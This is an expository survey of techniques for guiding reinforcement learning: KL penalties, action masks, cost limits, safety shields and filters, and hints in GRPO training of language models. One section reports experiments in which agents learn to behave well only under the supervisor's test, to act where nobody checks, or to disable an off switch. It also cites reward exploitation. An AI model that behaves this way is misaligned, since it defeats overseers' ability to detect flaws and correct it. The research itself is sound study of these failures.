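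An attempt to build a similar system shows how much the details of such a reward matter. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies scored about 30 on a benchmark where GIGAFLOW scored 93. The gap is little evidence about self-play in general, because they used much smaller networks and far less simulated driving, but some of the failures came from the reward.

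The reward penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. Some cars learned to go around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. The reward also had no penalty for running stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs. The cars generally stopped at stop signs only when another vehicle was approaching.

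A penalty for departing from human driving would discourage the detour through the oncoming lane even if no designer had anticipated it, because people almost never drive that way. It would also discourage a useful new manoeuvre for the same reason. *TerraZero* (2026), which trains driving agents without demonstrations, argues that Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method has this problem because it ties behaviour to the recorded drivers, when self-play could explore beyond them.

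### The same penalty in language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this stage. The mathematics is the same as in Diplomacy, except that the actions are whole answers and λ is usually written as β. In practice, the program adds up the penalty token by token. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, that token contributes log 3, or about 1.1, before multiplication by β.

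With language models, the penalty for moving away from the reference keeps answers close to text that the reward model can rate reliably, rather than close to the behaviour of another player. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have compared. Far from that text, a language model may learn to give strange answers that get high ratings but that no person would like. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy from moving too far from a known distribution. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a language model for catalyst research, keeps the penalty to prevent worse language, drifting formats and answers that exploit the reward.

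This argument is weaker for training on mathematics and programming problems. A program that compares final answers works equally well however unusual the reasoning is, and good reasoning may be very different from what the starting model usually writes. Some recipes for reasoning models therefore drop the penalty. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), for example, sets β to zero, citing other work from 2025 in which models performed better without the penalty.

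Such results may partly reflect how GRPO implements the penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard method subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. GRPO also estimates the penalty from text generated by a slightly older copy of the policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO does not correct for the difference between this copy and the current policy, so its updates generally do not follow the intended penalty. A model that performs better without GRPO's penalty might therefore still have benefited from a correctly implemented one.

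Removing the penalty can also make training unstable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed on tasks with a reward only at the end, and its errors increased as training continued. But these models started from random weights, and the penalty measured their distance from the recent policy that had generated the attempts. The result supports limiting how far the policy moves in one update, but it isn't evidence for keeping the policy near human text.

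In theory, the penalty should also preserve diversity. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so the best policy keeps correct solutions in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model writes one correct solution 3% of the time and another 1%, the trained model should write them about 75% and 25% of the time. Without a penalty, a model that writes only the first solution earns as much reward as one that writes both. Losing rarer solutions this way would be consistent with the drop in pass@256 that Yue and colleagues found.

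The protection is weak at typical settings, though. By the formula above, a model that drops the rarer solution entirely loses β × log(1/0.75), while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The loss is about 0.01 at β = 0.04 and 0.0003 at β = 0.001, two values used in *Target Policy Optimization*. Random variation during training could easily outweigh that.

The penalty is also limited as a guard against forgetting, because it is computed only on the training problems. If those are all mathematics problems, the model can become worse at writing letters without increasing the penalty, unless the same change also affects how it writes about mathematics.

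## Restricting what the agent can see and do

A KL penalty discourages some behaviour but still allows it. Designers can also rule behaviour out by limiting what the agent observes, which actions it can choose or which of its choices take effect. The agent then has less to learn, but it may come to depend on the restriction, as Huang and Ontañón's agents came to depend on their action mask.

### Fixed interfaces

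Some restrictions are so routine that researchers hardly think of them as guidance. In the usual setup for Atari games, the agent chooses an action once every four frames, and the software repeats it in between. The software shrinks the screen from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84, removes the colour and gives the agent several recent images at once. It clips every reward to between −1 and 1, and often ends the episode when the player loses a life, even if the game would continue.

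Repeating each action for a fixed number of frames means the agent doesn't have to learn how long to hold a button, but it can't react until the repeat ends. Sticky actions, which repeat moves at random, serve a different purpose, which is to expose memorised sequences. Clipping rewards keeps them on a similar scale when scores are in the single digits in one game and the thousands in another, but the agent can no longer learn which prizes are worth more. Suppose one route collects three coins worth 1 point each and another collects a jewel worth 100. If each reward is capped at 1 and there is no discounting, the routes return 3 and 1, so the agent goes for the coins.

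Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent could learn these settings itself. Their agent chose both an action and how many times to repeat it, up to six. Instead of clipping rewards, it rescaled its returns using their running average and spread, and it adjusted its discount factor during training. A network with memory processed the full colour screen. They trained this agent on 57 Atari games, then replaced one learned part at a time with the standard rule or with nothing.

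| Part | Learned version compared with the standard rule | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| Action repeats | Almost as good | Competitive at first, then stopped improving |
| Discount factor | Slightly better | Very poor |
| Reward scale | Clearly worse | Very poor |
| Screen processing | Better | Not tested |

Clipping was the only standard rule with a clear advantage. Hessel and colleagues suggest this is because collecting rewards often, whatever their size, is a good strategy in many Atari games. If so, clipping gives the agent a hint about the task as well as making the numbers easier to handle. The hint is sometimes wrong, as in Centipede, where the agent trained with clipped rewards got stuck with a poor strategy and rescaling did much better.

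Hessel and colleagues then trained both kinds of agent on 28 simulated control tasks without retuning either. On average, the agent with learned parts did much better than the other, and it also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks. The test changed all the parts at once, so it doesn't show which Atari rule hurt the other agent. Distortion from clipping probably wasn't the cause, since all the rewards in these tasks were already between 0 and 1.

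### OpenAI Five

Fixed rules can also handle whole parts of a task. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five trained for ten months by playing against itself, but hand-written scripts set the order in which heroes bought items and abilities, controlled the courier, and selected which items to keep in reserve.

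The system acted on every fourth frame and received about 16,000 values describing the game instead of images of the screen. It supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its matches excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

The agent's reward included points for events such as collecting resources and characters dying, as well as for winning. The researchers wrote this reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. They considered the extra points important for successful training. To reflect the contest between the teams, they subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own.

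OpenAI Five learned to move, fight and coordinate, but scripts handled its purchases. It still had to cope with varied purchases, because the training games partly randomised them. Berner and colleagues thought the system could eventually play better without the scripts, but it reached a superhuman level before they tried removing them. Some later competitions banned such hand-made features.

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the 7,257 public games it played over four days. That total includes 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Both the scripts and the learned policy contributed to these results, and the win rate doesn't measure how much each contributed.

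### Action masks

An *action mask* restricts which actions the agent can choose in each state. A policy network usually gives each action a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. In an example from Huang and Ontañón, four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability drops to nearly zero, and each of the others rises to 33%.

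Suppose the agent now chooses the first action and receives a return of 1. These are the directions in which the update pushes the four scores:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The agent never learns that the action is invalid because the gradient for that action is zero. Huang and Ontañón proved that the masked update is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. They also tried using the mask only to choose actions and computing the update as if there were no mask. On the smallest map, these agents learned to cross to the far side for extra resources, and their return reached almost 60. But their policies changed erratically between updates, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training steps to solve the task, compared with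 18% for agents trained with the ordinary mask.

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents on the two largest maps wasted about 150 to 165 of their 200 steps on squares with no unit to command. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 1 for invalid commands instead of a mask learned to give no invalid commands, but they also harvested nothing.

Zabounidis and colleagues explain one way that training without a mask goes wrong. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 possible actions, the command to descend works only on a staircase. An agent that hasn't found a staircase learns that descending is useless. Because the same network weights produce its choices everywhere, it also becomes less likely to descend on staircases it has never seen. The probability of descending on a staircase fell from about 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and took more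 than 100 million frames to climb back above 1%.

With enough training, the unmasked agents nearly caught up, but the masked agents collapsed when they lost the true mask.

| Training | Return with the true mask | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask, plus predicting which actions are valid | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The agents in the last row scored 5.6 points lower when they used their own predictions instead of the true mask. The paper reports a drop of 0.7, but that is the difference between 43.2 and the score of the agents that trained without a mask.

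The collapse to −0.9 is much worse than the drops Huang and Ontañón saw, where agents kept between 43% and 84% of their return. But the two tests may not be equivalent. Zabounidis and colleagues report the −0.9 for agents using predicted masks, and those agents had not been trained to predict which actions are valid, so inaccurate masks may have caused some of the drop.

### Cost limits

A mask requires someone to know in advance which actions to forbid. Often the designer knows only which outcomes to limit, such as damage or energy use. The formal name for the usual reinforcement learning problem is a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the agent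 has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The standard way to solve this is to put a price λ on each unit of cost, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The agent searches for the policy that maximizes L, and the training program searches for the multiplier λ that minimizes this maximum. In practice, the program raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below it. If λ is fixed, the limit becomes a penalty. A KL penalty is a soft limit of this kind.

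Suppose a delivery robot has two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and does 4 units of damage per trip, while the slow one earns 6 and does no damage. Damage must average at most 1 unit per trip. If the robot goes fast on a fraction q of its trips, it earns 6 + 4q and does 4q damage per trip on average. The limit allows q to be at most one quarter, so the best permitted policy is to go fast on a quarter of trips, which earns an average of 7.

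No fixed penalty leads the robot to this policy. With a penalty of λ, the fast policy is worth 10 − 4λ and the slow one is worth 6. If λ is below 1, the robot does best by always going fast, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it does best by always going slowly, and gets 1 less reward than it could within the limit. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two is worth 6, so the penalty doesn't favor the right one.

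Adjusting the penalty weight λ during training can produce the mixture. Suppose λ starts at 0.9 and changes after each round by 0.1 times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. The robot first goes fast and exceeds the limit by 3, so λ rises to 1.2. It then goes slowly, and λ falls by 0.1 per round, to 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. If the robot goes slowly when the two speeds tie at 1.0, the cycle repeats with one fast round in every four. The robot then earns an average of 7 per round at an average cost of 1, but if the designer stops training and keeps only the latest policy, the robot will always go fast or always go slowly.

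The limit also applies only to the average, so a quarter of the trips still do 4 units of damage each. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) point out in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that constrained reinforcement learning limits the expected total cost but doesn't guarantee safety in each state during training. The agent has to cause damage to discover which actions are harmful. A cost limit therefore leaves the agent much more to learn than a mask does, which makes it a poor choice when a single accident is unacceptable.

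### Shields and human overseers

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks unsafe ones. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that allows an action only if a backup controller could keep the system safe in every state that might follow. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. This can hurt performance, and the system may oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

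A shield can also work as a mask. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program uses a model of a slippery grid with lava to compute the risk of every action in every state, then removes the actions that are too dangerous. The agent can then concentrate on learning to reach the goal, without having to learn to avoid lava by falling into it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds shields from rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never enters the lava". In all its tests, the shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and they usually learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

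When no such model exists, a person can block the agent's actions. For *Trial without Error* (2017), a person watched an agent play Atari games for four hours and blocked its catastrophic moves. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over. It prevented all the simple catastrophes but only reduced the number of more complex ones, partly because the agent found situations in which the program failed to block it. In harder environments, the method would also need more human labour than is feasible.

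For robots, a common type of shield is a filter that changes an unsafe action as little as possible. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe, such as its distance from a wall minus a safety margin. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where the designer chooses α. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the margin can approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away can approach at only half a metre per second. If the second robot tries to go faster, the filter slows it to half a metre per second.

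This makes it hard for the robot to learn from its mistakes. Whether it proposes 1 or 3 metres per second, the filter outputs the same movement and the robot gets the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to penalize the agent more for larger corrections.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends estimating values from the action the filter carried out rather than the one the agent proposed, since otherwise results are attributed to actions that never happened. But then the agent has no record of what the unsafe action would have done. Whichever action is used, the agent never experiences a crash, so it needs an extra signal to learn that its proposal was bad.

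A filter that stays in place doesn't have to make the final policy worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn the best safe policy by optimising only for the task, as long as a separate filter keeps it safe and is permissive enough.

### How algorithms respond to an override

An agent might learn to avoid being overridden, or it might keep trying the same forbidden action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that which it does depends on how its algorithm estimates future rewards. Three of the algorithms they studied estimate an action's return as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, but they calculate that value differently.

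| Algorithm | Value it uses for the next state |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The value of the best action there |
| Virtual Sarsa | The value of an action drawn from the agent's policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | The value of the action the agent actually carries out |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa don't use the replacement action when they estimate future reward. Langlois and Everitt proved that, with a table of values and enough exploration, both learn the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account, so the agent avoids states where they happen, but it still chooses its current action as if nobody will change it.

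They also tested an evolution strategy, which tries many versions of a whole policy and favours those with the highest total reward. This approach can find any way to avoid an override, including deceiving the supervisor.

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent goes to the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. To ensure exploration, 10% of the time the environment sends the agent to the option it didn't choose. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The last column shows the average undiscounted reward, calculated from these rules.

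| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would average 1.8. Q-learning values the real task at 3, the reward for exploiting it, so the agent tries to exploit it and the supervisor stops it every time. Empirical Sarsa learns that choosing reality leads to an abort, so the agent goes where nobody checks. The evolution strategy finds a policy that behaves well only in the supervisor's test. Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learning agent is arguably the best of these despite its low score, because it makes the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

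Two other experiments show that ignoring interventions can be good or bad. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did the opposite.

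A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by changing what the agent records. If a Q-learning agent records the move it intended while drunk, rather than the random move it made, it treats the whisky's effects as part of the world and learns to avoid them. If it records the action actually taken when the supervisor intervenes, it still has no reason to disable the switch.

These experiments used very small environments, and the proofs cover tables of values, not neural networks. Still, the results show a conflict between two things a designer may want, because an agent that ignores its supervisor has no incentive to resist supervision but also keeps trying the forbidden action. In the first experiment, the Q-learning agent would exploit the real task as soon as the supervisor left.

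### When the shield comes off

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested whether safe behaviour lasts after training with a filter. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Some versions trained with a filter, and some received a reward that penalised them for proposing unsafe actions and for the corrections those actions required. The researchers tested each version in 1,000 random environments.

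| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The robot did worse when trained with only the filter than when trained with no protection. Adding the safety reward solved most of the problem, but the reward alone did nearly as well as both together (91.9% against 92.7%), a gap small enough to be due to chance. The filter helped more clearly when random disturbances affected the robot's motion (91.7% with it, 87.6% without), and it prevented crashes during training. Yang and colleagues also used both parts to train a humanoid robot, which then climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps without a filter, while a version trained with neither part stumbled on them.

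The problem gets harder when several robots have to avoid each other. Gadipudi and colleagues used the filter while training three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles, then tested them without it. With a standard algorithm that learned from the actions the robots proposed, 98.3% of episodes included a collision. Learning only from the filtered actions the robots carried out cut this to 8.0%.

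The remaining collisions had a different cause. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no experience of handling them. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore created artificial near-collisions, computed the filter's response to each and trained the policy to imitate those responses, a form of distillation. They also tested the three-robot policies, without retraining, on 16 robots among two obstacles.

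| Training | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Standard algorithm plus distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Executed actions plus distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% |

Nearly all the safety came from imitating the filter. The reward mainly helped the robots reach their goals. With 16 robots, 99.6% did so under the full method, compared with 92.6% under distillation alone.

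The full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings when each robot sensed only its surroundings. When the robots saw the whole scene, 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting included a collision, apparently because the robots tried to cut through narrow gaps instead of waiting. In 17 of 18 test flights with small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. With several robots, Yang and colleagues' method had collisions in up to 67% of episodes. Its safety reward discourages robots from approaching any obstacle, even though they can't get through a crowded crossing without doing so.

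Gadipudi and colleagues also proved that small errors don't build up, at least for robots that can change speed instantly. With α = 1 per second, if a robot never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than 0.05 metres per second, it can cross the safety margin by at most 5 centimetres.

One reason to remove the filter is its computing time, since it has to process all the robots together. For 20 robots, it took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the available time, while each robot's own policy took 0.6. If a filter is fast enough, the designer can leave it on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the policy learns tactics that rarely trigger it. The agent still depends on the filter, but this is a problem only if the filter fails or someone replaces it.

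## Giving hints to language models during training

A robot can keep its safety filter after training, but a language model usually has to work without hints. A hint is information about how to solve one particular problem, and writing one normally requires the solution. Solutions are available for training problems but not for most of the problems people want a model to solve. A hint is therefore only worth giving during training if it makes the model better at solving problems without hints.

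Researchers use hints mainly because GRPO (short for group relative policy optimisation) learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails.

### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO compares the solutions in a group by converting each one's reward r (1 if the checker accepts it, 0 if not) into an *advantage*:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

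The update makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

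If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts gives no signal is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 99% | 92% |

A hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 30% cuts the share of wasted groups from 92% to 6%. Raising the success rate further gains little, and if the hint is so strong that the model always succeeds, every group is wasted.

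The model misses little when every solution in a group is right, because it can already solve the problem. It has the most to learn on problems where every solution in the group fails. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, counted the training problems for which a model never wrote a correct solution during a whole GRPO run. These made up 40% of the problems for Llama-3.2-3B, a weak model, and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, which had already had a lot of reinforcement learning.

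Having the model write more solutions per problem helps, but at a success rate of 1% it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Another common remedy is to skip problems on which every attempt failed and draw new ones, which biases training towards easier problems.

### How much a hint gives away

Hints range from a vague suggestion to the answer itself. One of the training problems in Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, asks how many edges a rectangular prism has after someone cuts off all eight corners. Hints for it might look like this:

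| Type of hint | Example |
|---|---|
| An idea | Think about what one cut does to the edges. |
| A plan | Count the original edges, work out how many each cut adds, then combine the two. |
| Part of the solution | The prism has 12 edges, and each cut adds 3. |
| The answer | 36 |

Hints further down the table help the model succeed more often but leave it less of the work to do. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a hint like "try factoring the left-hand side", which suggests something the model might have thought of, from one that does the critical step for the model by writing out the factors.

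Some guidance does not reveal any of the solution. Phan and colleagues trained a model on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. When an attempt failed, a program gave the model feedback on the error, for example that its result was 12 too low. The model then solved 36.67% of the test puzzles, compared with 40.00% for a model that saw parts of worked solutions. All the reported scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test probably had 30 puzzles, which would mean the two models differed by one puzzle.

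### One problem in the training loop

The methods differ in their details, but most follow the same steps when the model fails. For the prism problem, they would be:

1. The model writes eight solutions without a hint, and the checker finds that all eight are wrong.
2. The program adds a hint to the problem. The hint may come from the reference solution, from another model or from the model itself.
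3. The model writes eight new solutions, this time with the hint in front of it.
4. The checker compares each final answer with 36. It ignores the reasoning.
5. If three of the eight are correct, each of those gets an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others gets −0.77, and the program updates the model.

If all eight fail again, the program can try a stronger hint or leave the problem for later. Test problems never include hints.

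In Phan and colleagues' actual run, the model first answered 24. The program then showed it this answer, a note that the answer was wrong, and the first part of the reference solution. That part stopped mid-word because the program divides solutions by counting characters, but the model still reached 36.

### Whether the hint stays in the update

In the last step, the program can make the successful solution more likely given either the problem and the hint or the problem alone.

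Keeping the hint in the input during GRPO's update is the mathematically consistent choice, because the model wrote the solutions with the hint present. The update correctly improves the policy for problems with hints, but nobody will use that policy after training. Any benefit on problems without hints is a side effect of using the same network weights for both inputs.

Removing the hint before the update trains the model on the prompt without the hint, but a policy-gradient update assumes that each solution appears as often as the current policy would write it from that prompt. Suppose the model writes a certain solution 20% of the time with the hint and 0.01% of the time without it. If the program removes the hint and updates as usual, the solution appears 2,000 times as often as the update assumes. Giving the solution 1/2,000 of its normal weight would correct this, but then the hint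 would have hardly any effect.

Liao and colleagues tested whether to include the hint in the training update, using about 4,500 problems that Qwen3-4B had never solved in earlier training. In both versions, the model wrote its solutions with the hint. It averaged 59.2% on six mathematics benchmarks when the update included the hint and 56.5% when it did not.

Phan and colleagues remove the hint anyway, but they avoid most of the mismatch by applying GRPO only to solutions written without a hint. They treat successful hinted solutions as examples to imitate, with a small weight, and discard the failed ones. Imitation doesn't require the examples to come from the current policy. Liao and colleagues' test counts against removing the hint from a GRPO update but doesn't cover imitation, so the two results are compatible.

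Imitation has its own risk, because a solution that made sense beside a hint may not make sense without it, and the checker can't detect this. One solution that Phan and colleagues' program accepted was for a problem about finding a square number with a square number of factors. The solution brought in "perfect numbers", which are irrelevant, before reaching the correct answer, 36, and the model then trained on all of it.

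### Hints the model writes for itself

The simplest way to limit dependence on hints is to give as few as possible. In Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, the model reads the reference solution and writes its own hint, a plan without the calculations. Hints come in three strengths. The program starts without a hint and moves to the next strength only if all the solutions in the group fail, so it stops at the weakest hint that produces a success. As Llama-3.2-3B improved, it needed hints on fewer problems.

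| Model | GRPO | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.7% | 70.0% |

These scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, without hints. The gains are modest, and on Qwen2.5-7B the training took 2.3 times as long. A faster version, which sets the hint strength from the model's success rate in the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and gained only 0.2 to 1.1 points over GRPO. Liao and colleagues did not test what GRPO would achieve with the extra time. They also report each method's best result from checkpoints saved every 50 steps, which makes all the scores somewhat higher than they would be in practice.

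Hints from a stronger model worked less well. Liao and colleagues also tested an earlier method, Scaf-GRPO, with hints written by GPT-5.2. It did slightly worse than GRPO without hints on all three models. They suggest the hints may have revealed too much.

It also helps to write new hints as the model changes. On the hardest problems, ten different hints per problem, all written before training, beat a single fixed hint by 0.9 points. New hints from the current model beat those ten by another 2.0 points. One reason may be that GRPO gets the most signal when the model succeeds about half the time, and the hint needed for that changes as the model improves.

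### Rewarding hints that the model can do without

A hint can produce a good mix of successes and failures but teach the model only how to use hints. Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints that avoid this. The second model receives the problem, one failed solution and the reference solution.

They measure how far a correct solution depends on the hint by comparing its probability with and without it:

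ρ = log π(solution | problem and hint) − log π(solution | problem).

If the model is ten times as likely to write the solution with the hint, ρ is log 10, or about 2.3. Let p_h be the success rate with the hint and p the success rate without it. The probability of any correct solution is the success rate multiplied by that solution's share of all correct solutions. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the correct solutions written with the hint gives

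average ρ = log(p_h/p) + D,

where D is the KL divergence between the correct solutions the model writes with the hint and those it writes without it. D is never negative, so

p ≥ p_h × exp(−average ρ).

If a hint raises the success rate to 30% and the average ρ is log 10, the model must already solve the problem without the hint at least 3% of the time. If the average ρ is log 1,000, this minimum drops to 0.03%.

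The inequality shows that hints with low reliance lead to solutions that the model could sometimes find alone. Rewarding such hints therefore makes existing abilities more dependable, which is also what Yue and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly does. Xia and colleagues present the inequality as a result about transfer, but it describes the model at one moment and doesn't predict how much an update will help.

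The hint writer's reward is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by exp(−ρ/0.3), where ρ is now the average per token. If the hint reveals the answer or a key calculation, the program gives a penalty of 0.2 instead. Dividing by the number of tokens weakens the reliance term. A hint that makes a 500-token solution 1,000 times as likely has a ρ of about 0.014 per token, which lowers the reward by less than 5%. But small differences can still affect what the hint writer learns, because it also learns through GRPO, which compares four hints for the same problem.

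The reliance term did change the hints. One problem was to find the path of the point where two moving lines meet. Without the term, the hint writer produced a 108-word hint that defined the coordinates and specified which equations to write, and the model solved the problem in three of eight attempts. With the term, the hint writer gave 18 words of advice to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and the model succeeded in one of eight attempts.

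Xia and colleagues' other example of a conceptual hint is less convincing. It concerns the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid and gives the result as "just above 25". The correct answer is exactly 25, so the hint nearly reveals it, despite the penalty for doing so.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL without the reliance term | 23.7% | 42.7% |
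| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The reliance term added 0.9 and 1.5 points. A HiLL step took 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step on Llama and 2.6 times as long on Qwen, which fails less often.

### Reducing the weight of hints

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Teach to Learn* that hints can go on influencing training after they stop being useful. With hints, problems the model can't solve alone keep producing groups of both correct and incorrect solutions, so those solutions keep contributing to the update. In tests with Qwen3-8B, the changes that improved solving with hints were often nearly at right angles to the changes that improved solving without them, so progress on one did little for the other. Unaided accuracy rose faster at first with several hints per failed problem but later declined, whereas with one hint it rose more slowly but kept rising.

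Their method, HATCH, multiplies the advantages of hinted solutions by a weight that falls as the model improves:

β = κ × (n/(n + m))⁵, with a maximum of 1.

Here n is the share of problems on which all unaided attempts fail, m is the share on which some succeed, and κ sets the overall strength. Both shares are running averages. With κ = 1, hinted solutions get a weight of 0.33 when n is four times m, and 0.03 when the two are equal.

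This follows the same principle as the fading advice of Behboudian and colleagues, except that the model's progress sets the speed and the designer doesn't have to guess it. On Qwen3-8B, the difference was large:

| Weight on hinted solutions | Average score without hints |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 47.6% |
| Constant | 45.0% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.3% |
| Falls exponentially in stages | 51.3% |
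| Falls as the model improves | 53.8% |

Keeping the weight of hinted solutions constant gave the clearest evidence that hints can do harm, since the model ended up worse than with no hints. But that test used many hinted solutions. HATCH keeps the solutions from all four hints it tries, so each failed problem adds 32 hinted solutions to the eight unaided ones. HiLL keeps only the eight from the best hint. It doesn't reduce their weight over time, yet it beat GRPO in the same study by 1.9 points on Qwen3-8B. On two smaller models, it led by only 0.4 and 0.7 points, which could be chance, since scores varied by up to 0.8 points (one standard deviation) between repeated runs.

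In HATCH, one model learns both to solve problems and to write hints, and the two tasks can pull its weights in opposite directions. HATCH therefore removes any part of the hint-writing update that conflicts with the solving update. Without this step, the score was 51.9%. As in Liao and colleagues' tests, hints prepared in advance by a larger model did less well, at 48.8%.

### Hints only after failure

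Phan and colleagues' method, RGPO, makes a single pass through the training problems without hints. It divides each reference solution into equal parts. The next time a problem comes up, RGPO reveals one more part if all the model's unaided attempts failed, and one fewer if any succeeded. The model also keeps attempting the problem without a hint, and RGPO trains it to imitate a hinted solution only if that solution scores higher than every unaided one.

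Splitting the attempts this way leaves fewer unaided ones, but it makes at least one success much more likely on hard problems. If a model succeeds 1% of the time alone and 30% of the time with a hint, eight unaided attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, while four unaided and four hinted attempts have a 77% chance.

A simulation shows what each part of the method is for. Each hard problem includes four difficult decisions with 16 options each, so an untrained policy gets all four right about once in 65,000 tries. The reference solutions are wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. A full hint also reveals the final answer.

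| Training | Success on new hard problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
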